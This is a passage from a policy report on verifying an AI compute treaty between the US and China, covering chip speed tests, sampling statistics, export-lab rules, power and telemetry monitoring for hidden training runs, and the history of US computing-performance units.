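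That noise would hide a single secret data centre. Scher and colleagues think intelligence services could probably locate sites as small as 10,000 H100-equivalents, less than 0.1 percent of the world's stock. Inspectors could find a site of that size by subtraction only if factories had recorded each chip's serial number. The draft treaty would require tracking from the factory onward, but for the millions of chips already sold, inspectors would have to rely on sales records, electricity use, informants and searches.

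## Testing whether a chip matches its declared rating

Even if inspectors had every chip's serial number, they would have to rely on the makers' stated speeds unless they ran some of the chips and timed them.

### Running the test

The state gives the inspectors a list of serial numbers, and they pick chips from it at random. They mount each chip in the kind of server it normally runs in, set the clock speed and power limit to the highest values the hardware allows, and cool the chip at least as well as the data centre does. A chip that overheats or reaches its power limit lowers its clock speed, so poor cooling would produce a low score.

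The speed test multiplies two large tables of random numbers, none of them zero. For tables of 8,192 by 8,192, the number of operations is:

2 × 8,192 × 8,192 × 8,192 = 1.1 trillion

An H100 running at its peak dense 16-bit speed would finish a matrix multiplication of about 1.1 trillion operations in 1.11 milliseconds. If it takes 1.5 milliseconds, it is performing 733 trillion operations per second. The inspectors repeat the multiplication for several minutes, timing it with their own clock, then test other matrix sizes and every number format the chip supports. They multiply each speed by the format's bit length, and the highest result is the chip's measured Total Processing Performance (TPP).

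Zeros would distort the result even on a GPU that cannot skip them. Transistors use much of their power when they switch, and tables full of zeros cause little switching, so the chip can hold a higher clock speed within the same power limit.

To test memory bandwidth, the inspectors time how long the chip takes to read a block of data far larger than its caches. An H100 should read its full 80 gigabytes in about 24 milliseconds. To check capacity, they write a different number to every address and read them all back. This won't reveal memory that the firmware (the chip's built-in control software) hides, so they would also have to count the memory stacks in the package. To test the links, they have a group of chips exchange data through all their ports in both directions at once.

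This kind of test could settle much of the uncertainty about the Cerebras WSE-3's rating. Three 16-bit tables of 65,536 by 65,536 take up 26 of the wafer's 44 gigabytes of memory, and multiplying two of them to produce the third takes 5.6 × 10^14 operations. At peak speed, a wafer with a dense TPP of 1,000,000 would need 9 milliseconds, and one with 250,000 would need 36 milliseconds. A time well under 36 milliseconds would rule out the lower rating.

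### Why measured speed falls short of the peak

The H100's theoretical peak assumes that all 132 of its active cores perform 4,096 operations on every tick of a 1.83 GHz clock:

132 × 4,096 × 1.83 ÷ 1,000 = 989 trillion operations per second

Heavy multiplication pushes the chip to its power limit, so the clock speed drops. At 1.4 GHz, the same formula gives 757 trillion, close to the 700 to 750 trillion that Blablová and Rahman report for the H100 in practice.

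Chips also lose time when the work doesn't divide evenly. If a GPU splits a multiplication into 133 equal blocks and each of its 132 cores takes one, the last block needs a second round in which 131 cores are idle. On a TPU with a 128-by-128 grid, a table 129 columns wide needs two passes, and the second is almost empty. So the inspectors have to try many sizes and keep the best result.

The gap between tested and peak performance differs between makers, so a single percentage allowance would favor some over others. Suppose an Ascend 910C performs 600 trillion operations per second in the test. If that is 74 percent of its peak, the share an H100 reaches, the peak is 811 trillion, but if it is 90 percent, the peak is 667 trillion. Its maker could declare any figure in between without contradicting the test.

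Inspectors can narrow this range by lowering the clock speed until power no longer limits the chip. At 1 GHz, an H100's theoretical maximum is 541 trillion operations per second, and a well-written program should get close to it. Inspectors divide the measured result by the clock speed to get the number of operations per tick. They then multiply that number by the chip's highest clock speed, found in a separate, lighter test, to get a figure close to the theoretical peak that TPP uses. A tolerance of a few percent might then be enough. The inspectors would need their own way to measure the clock, because firmware could report a false speed.

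A test can prove that a chip's declared rating is too low, but not that it is high enough. If a chip declared at 10,000 TPP runs at 11,000, the declaration is false, but if it runs at 8,000, the cause could be the power limit, a poorly written program or deliberate throttling. Volkswagen's diesel cars contained software that recognised emissions tests and reduced pollution while they lasted, and firmware could similarly slow a chip when it recognises a standard benchmark. Inspectors could make this harder by writing new test programs for each visit and by measuring power, since a chip that draws 350 watts in a server built to supply it with 700 may be throttled.

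The tolerance should therefore be narrow above the declared rating, covering only measurement error, and wide below it. A very low result should lead to questions rather than a finding of a violation. Exaggerated ratings also matter if states get credit for destroying chips, because a state could declare weak chips as strong ones and then scrap them.

### How many chips to test

If a maker has misstated the rating of a whole model, testing a handful of chips will show it. It takes many more tests to find a few fast chips mixed into a batch of slower ones. Suppose that 100 chips in a batch of 10,000, or 1 percent, are faster than declared. The chance that all *n* randomly chosen chips match the declaration is:

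(9,900 ÷ 10,000) × (9,899 ÷ 9,999) × … , with *n* factors

The chance of missing every misdeclared chip falls below 5 percent at *n* = 294, so inspectors have to test 294 chips for a 95 percent chance of finding at least one. A common shortcut, solving 0.99^*n* = 0.05, gives 299, which is slightly too high because it assumes that inspectors might draw the same chip twice.

| Misdeclared chips in a batch of 10,000 | Share | Tests for a 95 percent chance of finding one |
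|---|---|---|
| 500 | 5% | 59 |
| 100 | 1% | 294 |
| 10 | 0.1% | 2,588 |
| 1 | 0.01% | 9,500 |

These numbers are for a test that always detects a misdeclared chip. If it detects one only 80 percent of the time, the number of tests needed rises from 294 to about 370.

The number of tests needed hardly depends on batch size when batches are large. Finding a 1 percent share of misdeclared chips in a batch of a million takes 299 tests. But if the owner divides 10,000 chips into ten shipments of 1,000 and the inspectors want the same assurance about each, they need 258 tests per shipment, or 2,580 in all. A treaty would have to define a batch, or the two sides would argue about every delivery. Inspectors would have to test most of a small fleet, such as 155 of 200 Cerebras wafers to find a 1 percent share.

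The 1 percent standard may be stricter than a treaty needs. If 1 percent of the chips run at twice their declared speed, the fleet's declared aggregate TPP is 1 percent too low. Detecting a 5 percent share of such chips takes a fifth as many tests, and the possible error is still smaller than the disagreement over whether to count an H100's general cores.

### Laboratory testing under the January 2026 rule

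The closest working model is the US rule that lets exporters apply to sell chips like the H200 to China, within limits on TPP and memory bandwidth. Before a shipment leaves the United States, an independent laboratory has to review it. The Bureau of Industry and Security allows the laboratory to test a representative sample from each batch, which the laboratory chooses itself. It must confirm that four specifications are "at or below" the figures in the licence application:

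- TPP
- total DRAM bandwidth
- interconnect bandwidth
- co-packaged DRAM capacity, which is the amount of memory inside the chip's package

The laboratory must have its headquarters in the United States, do the testing there, and not be controlled by companies from China or certain other countries. It may not own a stake in the exporter, the buyer or any other party to the sale, or gain anything from the export except its fee. The Bureau can disqualify a laboratory at any time and for any reason. But the exporter picks the laboratory, so a laboratory that finds few problems may get more business.

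The rule leaves out most of what a treaty would need to specify. It sets no sample size, test program or tolerance, and it doesn't define a batch. If 1 percent of 10,000 chips were misdeclared, a laboratory that tested 10 chips would have only about a 10 percent chance of finding a misdeclared one. The exporter must declare the chip's peak power, but the laboratory doesn't have to confirm it as one of the four specifications it checks. Checking power could help reveal throttling. When it announced the rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security said the testing would verify "performance and security", but the rule describes no security test.

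The chips are sent through the United States for revenue as well as testing. CNAS's *Unpacking the H200 Export Policy* (2026) explains that the government wanted a quarter of the revenue, but the Constitution restricts taxes on exports. Manufacturers make these chips abroad, so bringing them to an American laboratory lets the government charge a 25 percent import tariff instead. IAPS's *New BIS Licensing Policy for H200s* doubts that this arrangement would survive a court challenge. Without the tariff, a laboratory near the factories in Asia might have been more practical.

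The rule has had limited use so far. In July 2026, a senior Commerce Department official told Congress that "very few" H200s had shipped, although the department had approved about ten Chinese buyers (Quaggin, 2026, *US says Nvidia's H200 exports to China remain 'trivial' despite approvals*). By mid-August, ByteDance and Tencent had each received about 10,000, according to the Financial Times (cited in Tom's Hardware, *First Nvidia H200 shipments reach China, ByteDance and Tencent take deliveries*).

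In its report for the quarter that ended in July, NVIDIA (2026) blamed low sales mainly on restrictions by the Chinese government, rather than on the laboratory inspections that its licences require in the United States. It also said it couldn't pass the tariff on to its customers. *Nvidia halts China AI chip shipments despite US approval* (Betz, 2026) reports that sales rose to $2.4 billion in the following quarter before NVIDIA stopped the shipments.

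That is roughly 80,000 chips at $30,000 each, the price implied by IAPS's estimate of the tariff revenue. If exporters followed the rule, laboratories can review shipments of this size within a few months. The certificates go to the exporter and the Bureau, and the rule doesn't require anyone to publish the results, so outsiders can't tell how many chips the laboratories tested or whether any failed. The rule also doesn't require another test after the chips reach China, where new firmware could change their speed.

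### Why one side's laboratory would not satisfy the other

Under the January rule, the United States relies on an American laboratory to check a US export limit, and China doesn't need to believe the result, but under a treaty each government would rely on tests of its rival's chips. The laboratory's independence from NVIDIA would do little to reassure China if US officials could disqualify the laboratory whenever they liked. China might suspect the laboratory of using poor programs on NVIDIA's chips and excellent ones on Huawei's, which would make the American fleet look smaller and China's look larger.

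Sending Huawei's chips to the United States would also let American engineers study the designs, and China could fear that the chips would come back with hidden changes. The United States would have the same worries about a laboratory in China. CNAS notes that Chinese law requires companies to assist the country's military and security organisations, so even a private laboratory could not promise to keep secrets from them.

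A joint team could test the chips in the building where they are installed. Both sides would agree on the test programs beforehand, and each would bring its own timer and power meter. If the owner refused to put tested chips back into service, replacing 294 H200s at $30,000 each would cost about $8.8 million, around 3 percent of the price of the 10,000-chip batch. Alternatively, each side could test half the sample in its own laboratory, and both would repeat the tests if the results differed. The two sides could learn this way that something was wrong, but not whose laboratory was at fault.

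### When honest declarations fail the test

A chip can miss its declared rating without anyone cheating, for example when several grades share one name, as with Huawei's Ascend 950PR. Within the 910B series, the 910B4 is about 11 percent slower than the 910B3, so an inspector who tested one against the other's rating would report a large error. Ratings should apply to an exact model number with a stated number of active cores.

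A speed test measures only the cores that are active during the test, so it misses disabled cores that could be switched on later. The H100's die has 144 cores, of which NVIDIA enables 132 in the SXM module and 114 in the PCIe card. If someone could switch on all 144, the SXM module's TPP would rise from 15,832 to about 17,270. The parties could agree to count any core that firmware could re-enable and to exclude only those the maker has permanently disabled, for example by burning out a tiny fuse on the die.

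Firmware can also change clock speeds and power limits. In 2021, NVIDIA sold a gaming card, the RTX 3060, with a limit that roughly halved its speed at mining cryptocurrency, then accidentally removed the limit in a driver released for developers. The January rule calls for exporters to explain any change to a model's specifications since its launch or an earlier shipment. A treaty could go further by rating each chip at the highest speed any firmware could allow and requiring a new test after updates that affect speed.

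A chip can fall short of its declared rating because of how it was tested. Huawei's published speed for the 910B includes its vector units, so a test that used only the matrix units would measure 6 to 10 percent less than that speed even on a perfect chip. Inspectors would have to run both kinds of unit, together if possible, or compare the result with a rating for the matrix units alone.

TPUs are harder to test independently because Google mostly rents them out instead of selling them. Inspectors can buy an H100 from a third party, take it apart and compare it with the chips in a declared data centre, but they would usually have to get a reference TPU from Google. They could run a speed test on a TPU rented through the cloud, but Google would control the firmware, the cooling and much of the software that compiles their program. Inspectors would have the same problem with a state's own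 secret processor, and they could not rent one either. The maker of such chips should hand over several units for both sides to examine before it installs the rest.

### Industry benchmarks as evidence

MLPerf, a set of benchmarks run by the industry group MLCommons, is the best-known public source for comparing the speeds of AI systems. Its training tests measure how long a system takes to train a given model to a fixed level of quality. Its inference tests measure how much work a system completes when running trained models, sometimes with a time limit for each answer. In the "closed" division, entrants must use equivalent models and can inspect and challenge each other's results.

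These results come from whole systems, including their memory, links and software, so they can't replace a chip's rating. They can show that a rating is too low. Suppose 512 chips finish a training job of 10^21 operations in one hour:

10^21 ÷ (512 × 3,600) = 543 trillion operations per second per chip

The chip's TPP must be at least 8,680 if the job used dense 16-bit arithmetic throughout, or half that if it used 8-bit arithmetic. Old benchmark results could therefore expose a state that later declares too low a rating.

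A low score proves much less than a high one, because immature software can make a good chip score poorly, as it probably did in the DeepSeek test of Huawei's 910C. A treaty that converted benchmark scores into ratings would reward a state for entering early with poor software by rating its chips too low.

Public benchmarks also cover these chips unevenly. NVIDIA entered the training and inference rounds in 2025, and Google entered TPUs in some of them. Huawei and Cerebras entered none, although Chinese research institutes had submitted results for the first Ascend 910 in 2020 and 2021. The benchmarks are therefore most useful for NVIDIA's chips, whose ratings are already the easiest to check. There are no recent results for the Ascends and wafers, which have the least certain ratings.

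## Counting the work done with an external module

Speed tests measure how fast a chip can run, but checking a limit on training runs also requires knowing how long the chip ran and how much of its capacity it used. The draft treaty by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues bans training runs of 10^24 operations or more. In a month, a thousand H100s can perform more or fewer operations than that, depending on how their owner uses them. An external module would have to determine whether they reached the limit, preferably without relying on the chips' self-reported data.

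### What a device outside the chip can observe

A module could pick up four kinds of signal. The host in the table is the ordinary processor that sends an AI chip its programs and data.

| Signal | What it can show | What the maker or owner still has to supply |
|---|---|---|
| Electric current or power | When the chip is busy, and roughly what kind of work it does | Chips for measuring the energy per operation |
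| Traffic between servers | How much data the chips exchange, and samples of it | The keys, if the traffic is encrypted |
| Traffic between host and AI chip | The programs and data the chip receives | The meaning of each instruction, and any keys |
| Counters on the chip | Utilization, clock speed, temperature, sometimes operations | The readings themselves |

The chip's own counters would be the easiest to use. According to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, an H100 already counts its floating-point operations, but NVIDIA built these counters for debugging, and software can reach them through the firmware. Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, point out that an owner could invent such readings or replay old ones from permitted work. Inspectors could avoid this problem by using their own current sensor, but they would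 need regular access to the building to protect it.

Network traffic reveals more than power use does but is much harder to record. Baker and colleagues estimate that a server's network connection carries around 100 gigabytes per second, which would fill a one-terabyte drive in 10 seconds, so a module could keep only random samples. For traffic between the host and the chip, Petrie and Aarne suggest plugging the module into a spare expansion slot or replacing the server's network card with one that also does the checking. NVIDIA lets other companies' devices read its GPUs' memory directly, but a skilled owner might falsify what the module reads.

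Access for an external module differs between chips. Gargiulo and Kulp clamped their sensor around the power cable of an H200 NVL, a plug-in card. An H100 SXM module draws its power through the server's circuit board, so inspectors would have to measure the whole server or have it modified. NVIDIA's links between chips are proprietary and, in the NVL72 rack, made of copper. Huawei's CloudMatrix384 uses optical links, and a passive splitter can copy their signals, though there are thousands of links.

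In a Google TPU pod, a sensor on the network cards would detect only the traffic between pods. On a Cerebras wafer, the cores exchange data inside the silicon, where no outside device can monitor it. But the wafer loads the weights of larger models from a separate memory system, and inspectors could monitor that connection to detect when a new set of weights arrives. Electricity is the only one of the four signals that inspectors can measure in much the same way on every make of chip.

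### Chip-hours as an upper bound

The simplest count multiplies the time the chips were running by their rated speed. For 1,000 H100s over 30 days, or 720,000 chip-hours, the most they could have done in 16-bit arithmetic is:

1,000 × 989.5 × 10^12 × 2,592,000 seconds = 2.56 × 10^24 operations

Well-tuned training typically reaches 35 to 50 percent utilization, or 0.90 × 10^24 to 1.28 × 10^24 operations, so this upper bound is two to three times the real figure. The bound also doesn't establish whether the owner crossed the draft treaty's line of 10^24 operations, which these chips reach at 39 percent utilization. In 8-bit arithmetic, the bound doubles to 5.13 × 10^24, and the owner would cross the line at any utilization above about 20 percent.

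The gap is far larger for other kinds of work. Baker and colleagues cite utilization from below 1 percent to around 90 percent, depending on the workload, the hardware and the programming. A data centre that generates text for a few users at a time could do less than a hundredth of the computation its chip-hours allow.

The bound also treats makes of chip unequally if some have better software. If an NVIDIA fleet ran at 45 percent utilization and an Ascend fleet at 25 percent, the bound would overstate NVIDIA's work by a factor of 2.2 and Huawei's by a factor of 4. For a wafer, the bound is also uncertain because the dense rate is uncertain. One WSE-3 running for 30 days could do at most 4.1 × 10^22 operations if skipping zeros accounts for a factor of eight in its advertised speed, or 1.6 × 10^23 if it accounts for a factor of two.

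Chip-hours are easy to verify. Cloud companies already record them for billing, and Baker and colleagues suggest checking them with an electricity meter on each server's power supply, plus sealed enclosures and cameras. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* rates billing records and coarse power metering as deployable now, and a tamper-resistant operation counter inside the chip as still needing research.

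Inspectors can tighten the bound by subtracting the work the owner has declared. In one method that Baker and colleagues describe, they convert the declared operations into chip-hours:

chip-hours explained = declared operations ÷ (peak operations per hour × utilization)

Suppose the owner of the 1,000 H100s declares a single training run of 10^24 operations, which took the whole month at 39 percent utilization. If the inspectors assume that a competent team would reach 50 percent, they will calculate that the run needed only about 561,000 of the 720,000 chip-hours. The other 159,000 will look suspicious, although the owner has hidden nothing. If the inspectors instead accept 39 percent when the owner actually reached 50, the owner could use those 159,000 chip-hours for an undeclared run of up to 2.8 × 10^23 operations, also at 50 percent utilization.

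Baker and colleagues propose basing the assumed utilization on the best results from similar jobs and clusters, and helping honest owners reach it. Between the United States and China, this help would mean giving engineering knowledge to a rival, perhaps for payment. The proposal would also require good public results for each make of chip, which are easiest to find for NVIDIA's.

### Estimating operations from energy

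Every operation uses some energy, so a power meter seems to offer a more direct count:

operations = energy in joules × operations per joule

The second factor is the difficult one. The next table uses the peak speeds and estimated power of the two large systems compared earlier, and assumes that each meter records one gigawatt-hour (3.6 × 10^12 joules).

| | NVIDIA GB200 NVL72 | Huawei CloudMatrix384 |
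|---|---|---|
| Dense 16-bit operations per second | 180,000 trillion | 300,000 trillion |
| Power | 134 kilowatts | 550 kilowatts |
| Operations per joule | 1.34 trillion | 0.55 trillion |
| Operations from one gigawatt-hour | 4.8 × 10^24 | 2.0 × 10^24 |

The same reading corresponds to about two and a half times as much work on NVIDIA's system as on Huawei's. An inspector who applied NVIDIA's efficiency to a Huawei data centre would overstate its work by that factor. Both results assume that the chips run at full speed. Real work needs more energy per operation because the chips draw power while they wait for data.

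Even for a familiar server, dividing energy use by rated power can undercount the hours it ran. *Measurement of Generative AI Workload Power Profiles* (2026) cites tests in which a server with eight H100s, rated at 10.2 kilowatts, peaked at 8.4 kilowatts while training. If 125 such servers each drew 8.4 kilowatts for 30 days, they would run for 90,000 server-hours and use 756 megawatt-hours. Dividing that energy by the rated power would give only about 74,000 server-hours.

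Efficiency also varies on a single chip. *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) reports the energy per operation when NVIDIA A100s multiplied matrices in five number formats. It ranged from 0.786 picojoules (trillionths of a joule) for 8-bit whole numbers that were all zero to 19.5 for 32-bit numbers, a factor of 25. Within 16-bit arithmetic alone, it ranged from 1.10 to 2.19 picojoules, mostly because some numbers make more transistors switch. A faster clock also raises the energy per operation because it needs a higher voltage, but the researchers couldn't control clock speed on their machines.

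They then calculated how much undeclared work a power reading could fail to rule out. Suppose an A100 spends 42 percent of its time on declared 16-bit work, at its peak of 312 trillion operations per second. Averaged over the whole period, that is 131 trillion per second. The power needed for it could be anywhere from 144 to 287 watts, a gap of 143 watts, and the chip's overhead power is uncertain by another 41. At 0.51 picojoules for the cheapest extra operation, these 184 watts could cover:

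184 ÷ 0.51 = 361 trillion operations per second

That is 1.16 times the chip's 16-bit capacity. The chip also has time to do this work, because it could perform 8-bit operations at twice the 16-bit speed in the remaining 58 percent of the period. In this worst case, the meter doesn't lower the limit on undeclared work already set by the chip-hours. It helps more on a chip that is mostly idle. With declared work at 10 percent of capacity, the chip-hours alone would allow undeclared work of 1.8 times capacity, and the meter cuts this to about 0.47 times.

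The worst case assumes that every uncertain quantity takes its least favorable value at once. In a test, Kimpson and colleagues ran pairs of jobs that used equal energy, and one job in a pair did more work than the other, by up to 41 percent of the chip's capacity. So the most that a meter can miss on an A100 is between 41 and 116 percent of the chip's capacity.

The upper bound falls to 0.34 if the inspectors run the declared work on their own chips, measure its energy, and know the clock speed of the original run. No method for checking the clock speed from outside is ready, and without it the bound stays near 1. The bound falls to 0.059 if the inspectors also assume that the chip was never cold and that any hidden work resembles two ordinary language-model calculations that the researchers measured.

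The bound of 0.34 also assumes that the inspectors' chips and the owner's differ by only 0.05 picojoules per operation. Measurements on three more A100s agreed to within 2 to 3 percent, which supports this assumption for chips of the same model. If the gap is 0.2 picojoules, the researchers' example for chips of different makes, the bound rises to about 0.54. They did not test Ascend, TPU or wafer-scale chips. The joint team that times a sample of each chip could measure its energy per operation in the same session with little extra effort.

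### Number formats and skipped multiplications

A power meter can't reliably distinguish 16-bit arithmetic from 8-bit or 4-bit arithmetic, because a rise in power could come from more operations, wider numbers or data that takes more energy to process. Weighting operations by bit length, as TPP does, doesn't solve this. On the A100s, with all-zero data, each additional 16-bit operation used 0.77 picojoules and each additional 8-bit operation used 0.53. A joule therefore powered 45 percent more operations at 8 bits than at 16, but 27 percent less work when operations were weighted by bit length.

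The programs that the host sends to the chip are a better guide to the number format used in a calculation than data on the network. Each instruction in a program specifies a format, whereas network data can mislead because chips often store weights in 4 bits and multiply them in 8. Baker and colleagues propose sampling these programs and re-running pieces of them to confirm that the instructions do what the chip's maker says. Inspectors would need a separate instruction manual for each make of chip.

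Skipped multiplications are even harder to count. When a chip skips a multiplication by zero, it uses almost no energy, so the power reading looks like that of a smaller job. A module on a Cerebras wafer could therefore measure how long the wafer was busy, but not how many multiplications it skipped in that time.

When a module can't identify the format, the safe assumption depends on what the treaty limits. If the limit is in operations weighted by bit length, inspectors can multiply chip-hours by TPP, because TPP already uses each chip's best format. If the treaty counts every operation equally, they must assume the fastest format the chip supports. For 1,000 B300s over 30 days, that raises the bound from 5.8 × 10^24 operations at 16 bits to 3.5 × 10^25 at 4 bits. The treaty could use the dense rate for skipped multiplications.

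### Recognizing training from power and counters

A module may not need to count operations if it can detect what type of work the chips are doing. Suppose the owner of the 1,000 H100s used 400,000 of the month's 720,000 chip-hours for training and the rest for serving users. If inspectors could confirm that, the upper bound on training would fall from 2.56 × 10^24 to 1.42 × 10^24 operations.

*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* noted in April 2026 that no published study had measured how often power-based detection of training gives false alarms. Several experiments have since begun to measure this.

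*Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (Rahman and Tajdari, 2026) describes a program that distinguishes training from other work using nine readings that NVIDIA chips report, including power, temperature and memory use, sampled once per second. It was 98.2 percent accurate over 1,404 runs on nine GPU models. When it was trained on one data-centre GPU and tested on another, accuracy stayed above 90 percent. This is encouraging for fleets that mix GPU models, at least if all of them are NVIDIA's. But the method works only if the owner cannot tamper with the readings.

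Gargiulo and Kulp used an external sensor instead of the chip's own readings. The sensor took 10 million samples per second from one H200, and they recorded 930 five-second traces of 17 language models and 25 other workloads. Their program separated training, inference and non-AI work with 97 percent accuracy on models it had not been trained on. Training was recognizable mainly by the weight update, which is limited by memory and draws less power than the calculations around it.

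*Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (Kimpson, 2026) tested a different approach on an H200. The program learned only what the declared work looked like, here idling and serving a small language model, and raised an alarm at anything else. In 23.4 hours of recordings, it detected all 188 episodes of training hidden within the serving work, typically after 3 seconds, and gave one false alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work.

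An alarm in that system means only that the chip did something undeclared, which could be a physics simulation. The program also depends on trustworthy recordings of the declared work. Recordings from a single day were not enough, since a check based on them flagged 29 percent of the same serving work on other days. The test used one small model, and an owner with hundreds of models would have far more to record.

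These sensors were attached to single chips, while treaty inspectors may only get a meter at the building's electricity supply. Training on many chips makes the building's power use rise and fall about once per second, because the chips all calculate together and then exchange results. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) simulated this pattern and found that a meter taking two readings per second could detect at least 96 percent of undisguised training runs from five minutes of data, with a false alarm rate of 1 percent. The study had no measurements from a real data centre, and other work with a similar rhythm would also set off the alarm.

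Disguising workloads reduces accuracy. Rahman and Tajdari's program detected only 43 to 87 percent of the hardest disguised workloads that it hadn't trained on. Disguise also cut training speed by 28 to 69 percent in Gargiulo and Kulp's tests. That matters for a count because an owner who loses half the speed gets half as much training from the same chip-hours.

All the physical measurements come from NVIDIA chips. Ascends and TPUs should show a similar rhythm when they train in large groups, since they also calculate and then exchange results. A wafer may look different because much of its communication stays on the silicon and overlaps with the arithmetic. Inspectors would need recordings from each make of chip before they could rely on an alarm, or on the absence of one.

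### Operations done twice

A chip can perform more operations than the model requires. During training, the chip calculates intermediate results in the forward pass through the model and needs them again in the backward pass. Storing them all takes a lot of memory, so developers often discard some and recalculate them. Training usually takes six operations per weight per token, two of them in the forward pass, so repeating the whole forward pass raises the total to eight.

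Baker and colleagues distinguish model operations, which count each necessary calculation once, from hardware operations, which also count repeated calculations. Developers usually declare model operations, but energy use depends on hardware operations. A run that the developer honestly reports as 0.9 × 10^24 operations could therefore involve 1.2 × 10^24 on the hardware, with the first figure below the draft treaty's limit and the second above it. A treaty has to specify which kind of operation its limit refers to.

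Baker and colleagues' energy-based method multiplies the declared model operations by an agreed ratio before comparing them with the measured total. A ratio of 1 leaves the least room for hidden work, but developers could not repeat any calculation, which would make training considerably less efficient. A ratio of 1.33 would allow one full repeat of the forward pass, and an owner who repeated nothing could use the difference for hidden work. The right ratio may also depend on the make of chip, since developers have more reason to repeat calculations on chips with less memory. Serving users involves no backward pass, so the declared operations and the measured total are normally equal.

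An owner might also declare work that never took place, or pad a program with useless calculations, to explain chip-hours spent on something else. Baker and colleagues suggest looking for near-identical declarations, checking the code for unused results, and asking for intermediate results as well as final ones. They consider padding the hardest to detect.

### Re-running declared work

Inspectors can repeat parts of the declared work to confirm that it happened as described. For training, the owner saves copies of the model at regular intervals. The inspectors pick an interval at random, start from the earlier copy, run the declared program on the declared data, and check whether the result matches the later copy. For a model that serves users, they repeat a random sample of requests. Scher and Thiergart would do this in a data centre that both sides trust not to leak the model, but no such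 data centre exists yet.

Inspectors can check a run with a manageable amount of work if the intervals are short. With a copy every five minutes, a 30-day run has 8,640 intervals. As with testing chips, about 300 random checks give a 95 percent chance of catching at least one false interval if 1 percent are false. Repeating those 300 intervals takes 3.5 percent of the original computation, or about 35 H100s running for a month to check the work of 1,000. With hourly copies, the run has only 720 intervals, and inspectors would have to repeat about a third of them for the same chance.

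The results will rarely match exactly, even if the owner is honest, because floating-point sums depend on the order of addition. A chip that keeps four digits and adds 1,000, 0.4 and 0.4 from left to right gets 1,000, because it rounds away each 0.4. If it adds the two small numbers first, it gets 1,000.8, which rounds to 1,001. A TPU with a 128-by-128 grid and an Ascend with smaller matrix units divide up the same multiplication differently, so they round at different points. The differences accumulate over thousands of training steps.

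Inspectors can deal with this by using the same make of chip and fixing the order of operations, or by measuring how much honest runs vary and tolerating differences of that size. According to Baker and colleagues, controlling the random variation of a single type of hardware seems to add little overhead when running a finished model. In some training experiments, this variation was also small compared with the signs of cheating. Variation between makes is a bigger problem, because inspectors who have to allow for it may also let through a run that someone has slightly altered.

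Sums of whole numbers come out the same in any order, as long as they don't overflow. The 8-bit matrix multiplications on Huawei's 910C use whole numbers, so another make of chip could reproduce them exactly. The steps between the multiplications generally use floating point, so their results could still differ slightly between chips.

For most work, then, each side would need a stock of the other's chips. The United States would need Huawei's Ascend chips, and China would need recent NVIDIA GPUs, which US export controls restrict. Google would have to supply TPUs, and Cerebras would have to supply wafers. A few dozen chips of each make might be enough for the example above, but they would have to be the exact models in use.

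### Rules that work on every make today

The rule an external module could best support now is a limit on chip-hours, weighted by each chip's TPP. It needs an electricity meter, a seal and a rating, and it works the same way for a GPU, an Ascend, a TPU or a wafer once the parties agree on the rating. The limit would have to be generous, because each hour counts as if the chip ran at full speed, while an honest owner gets perhaps 40 percent of that work.

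A rule that certain chips must stay switched off is even easier to check. An idle A100 still draws 63 to 96 watts, so inspectors should require the owner to disconnect the power instead of trying to tell idling from light work.

Limits on the data entering and leaving a group of chips are also nearly neutral, since a byte is the same on every make. Scher and Thiergart expect that such limits would need only minor changes to existing technology and no access to the owner's code. Suppose each chip in the group of 128 they describe generates about 2,000 tokens per second for users. At four bytes per token, the group's text amounts to about one megabyte per second. To train a model with 100 billion weights together with another group, the chips would have to send up to 200 gigabytes of 16-bit corrections after each step. Sending 200 gigabytes at one megabyte per second would take more than two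 days.

Developers can compress these corrections or send them less often, so the limit would need revision as methods improve. For a wafer, the boundary has to enclose the separate memory system, or loading weights normally would break the rule. The owner could still train smaller models within the boundary. The device that Cankaya and colleagues propose for a data centre's outside connections has the same gap, because it makes the results of hidden work hard to remove from the building but doesn't directly prevent the work.

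A cap on the operations performed cannot yet be enforced from outside on any make of chip, because neither chip-hours nor energy gives a close enough count. A ban on training in data centres that are allowed to serve users is closer to being enforceable for NVIDIA's chips, where experiments with sensors on single GPUs have gone well. Researchers would have to repeat those experiments on an Ascend, a TPU and a wafer to extend the ban to the other makes. They could do so before any treaty exists if they can get the hardware.

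## Choosing the treaty's unit and revising it

A limit on chip-hours weighted by Total Processing Performance (TPP) can last only as long as TPP remains a useful measure. US export officials have already replaced their own unit of computing performance, introducing new ones in 1991, 2006 and 2022 and the present one in 2023. A treaty between rivals would be much harder to amend than an export rule, so it helps to know why the earlier units became outdated.

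### US units since 1991

Composite Theoretical Performance (CTP), the unit of 1991, rated whole computers in millions of theoretical operations per second (MTOPS). The Export Administration Regulations' *Commerce Control List* (2001) gives the calculation. The exporter found the speed of each computing element, typically an arithmetic unit, and multiplied it by an adjustment for bit length:

adjustment = 1/3 + bit length ÷ 96

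A 64-bit operation therefore counted as 1 and a 16-bit operation as 1/2. The exporter then added up the elements at a discount. If they had separate memories and fast links, the fastest counted in full, the next 31 at 75 percent, the next 32 at 60 percent, the next 192 at 45 percent and the rest at 30 percent. A machine with 1,000 equal elements counted as:

1 + 31 × 0.75 + 32 × 0.60 + 192 × 0.45 + 744 × 0.30 = 353 elements

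The discount presumably reflected how hard it is to keep a large machine busy, but it would distort a national total. Ten separate 100-element machines together counted as 597, so a state could cut its declared total by about 40 percent just by connecting them.

The links also needed to carry 20 megabytes per second to earn the full percentages. An H100 exchanges 900 gigabytes per second with other chips, 45,000 times as much, so this test would no longer distinguish one AI system from another.

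The computer designer Gordon Bell attacked the CTP formula in *If You Like Pointless Exercises* while it was still a proposal. He objected that no machine could ever reach the speed CTP implied, whereas officials could check the older US measure by experiment. He also warned that fast logic on 16-bit data could earn the same rating as 64-bit arithmetic, and that buyers could assemble a supercomputer from machines below the threshold. Bell worked for a computer maker and had an interest in lighter controls, but both warnings proved correct.

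At first, officials kept CTP in use by raising the threshold. It was 260 MTOPS until 1998 and 6,500 in October 2001, and it rose to 190,000 in December 2003, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *High Performance Computer Update* (2003). The bureau admitted in *Implementation of New Formula for Calculating Computer Performance* (2006) that a related figure of 500 MTOPS elsewhere in the regulations had been repeatedly overlooked during this period.

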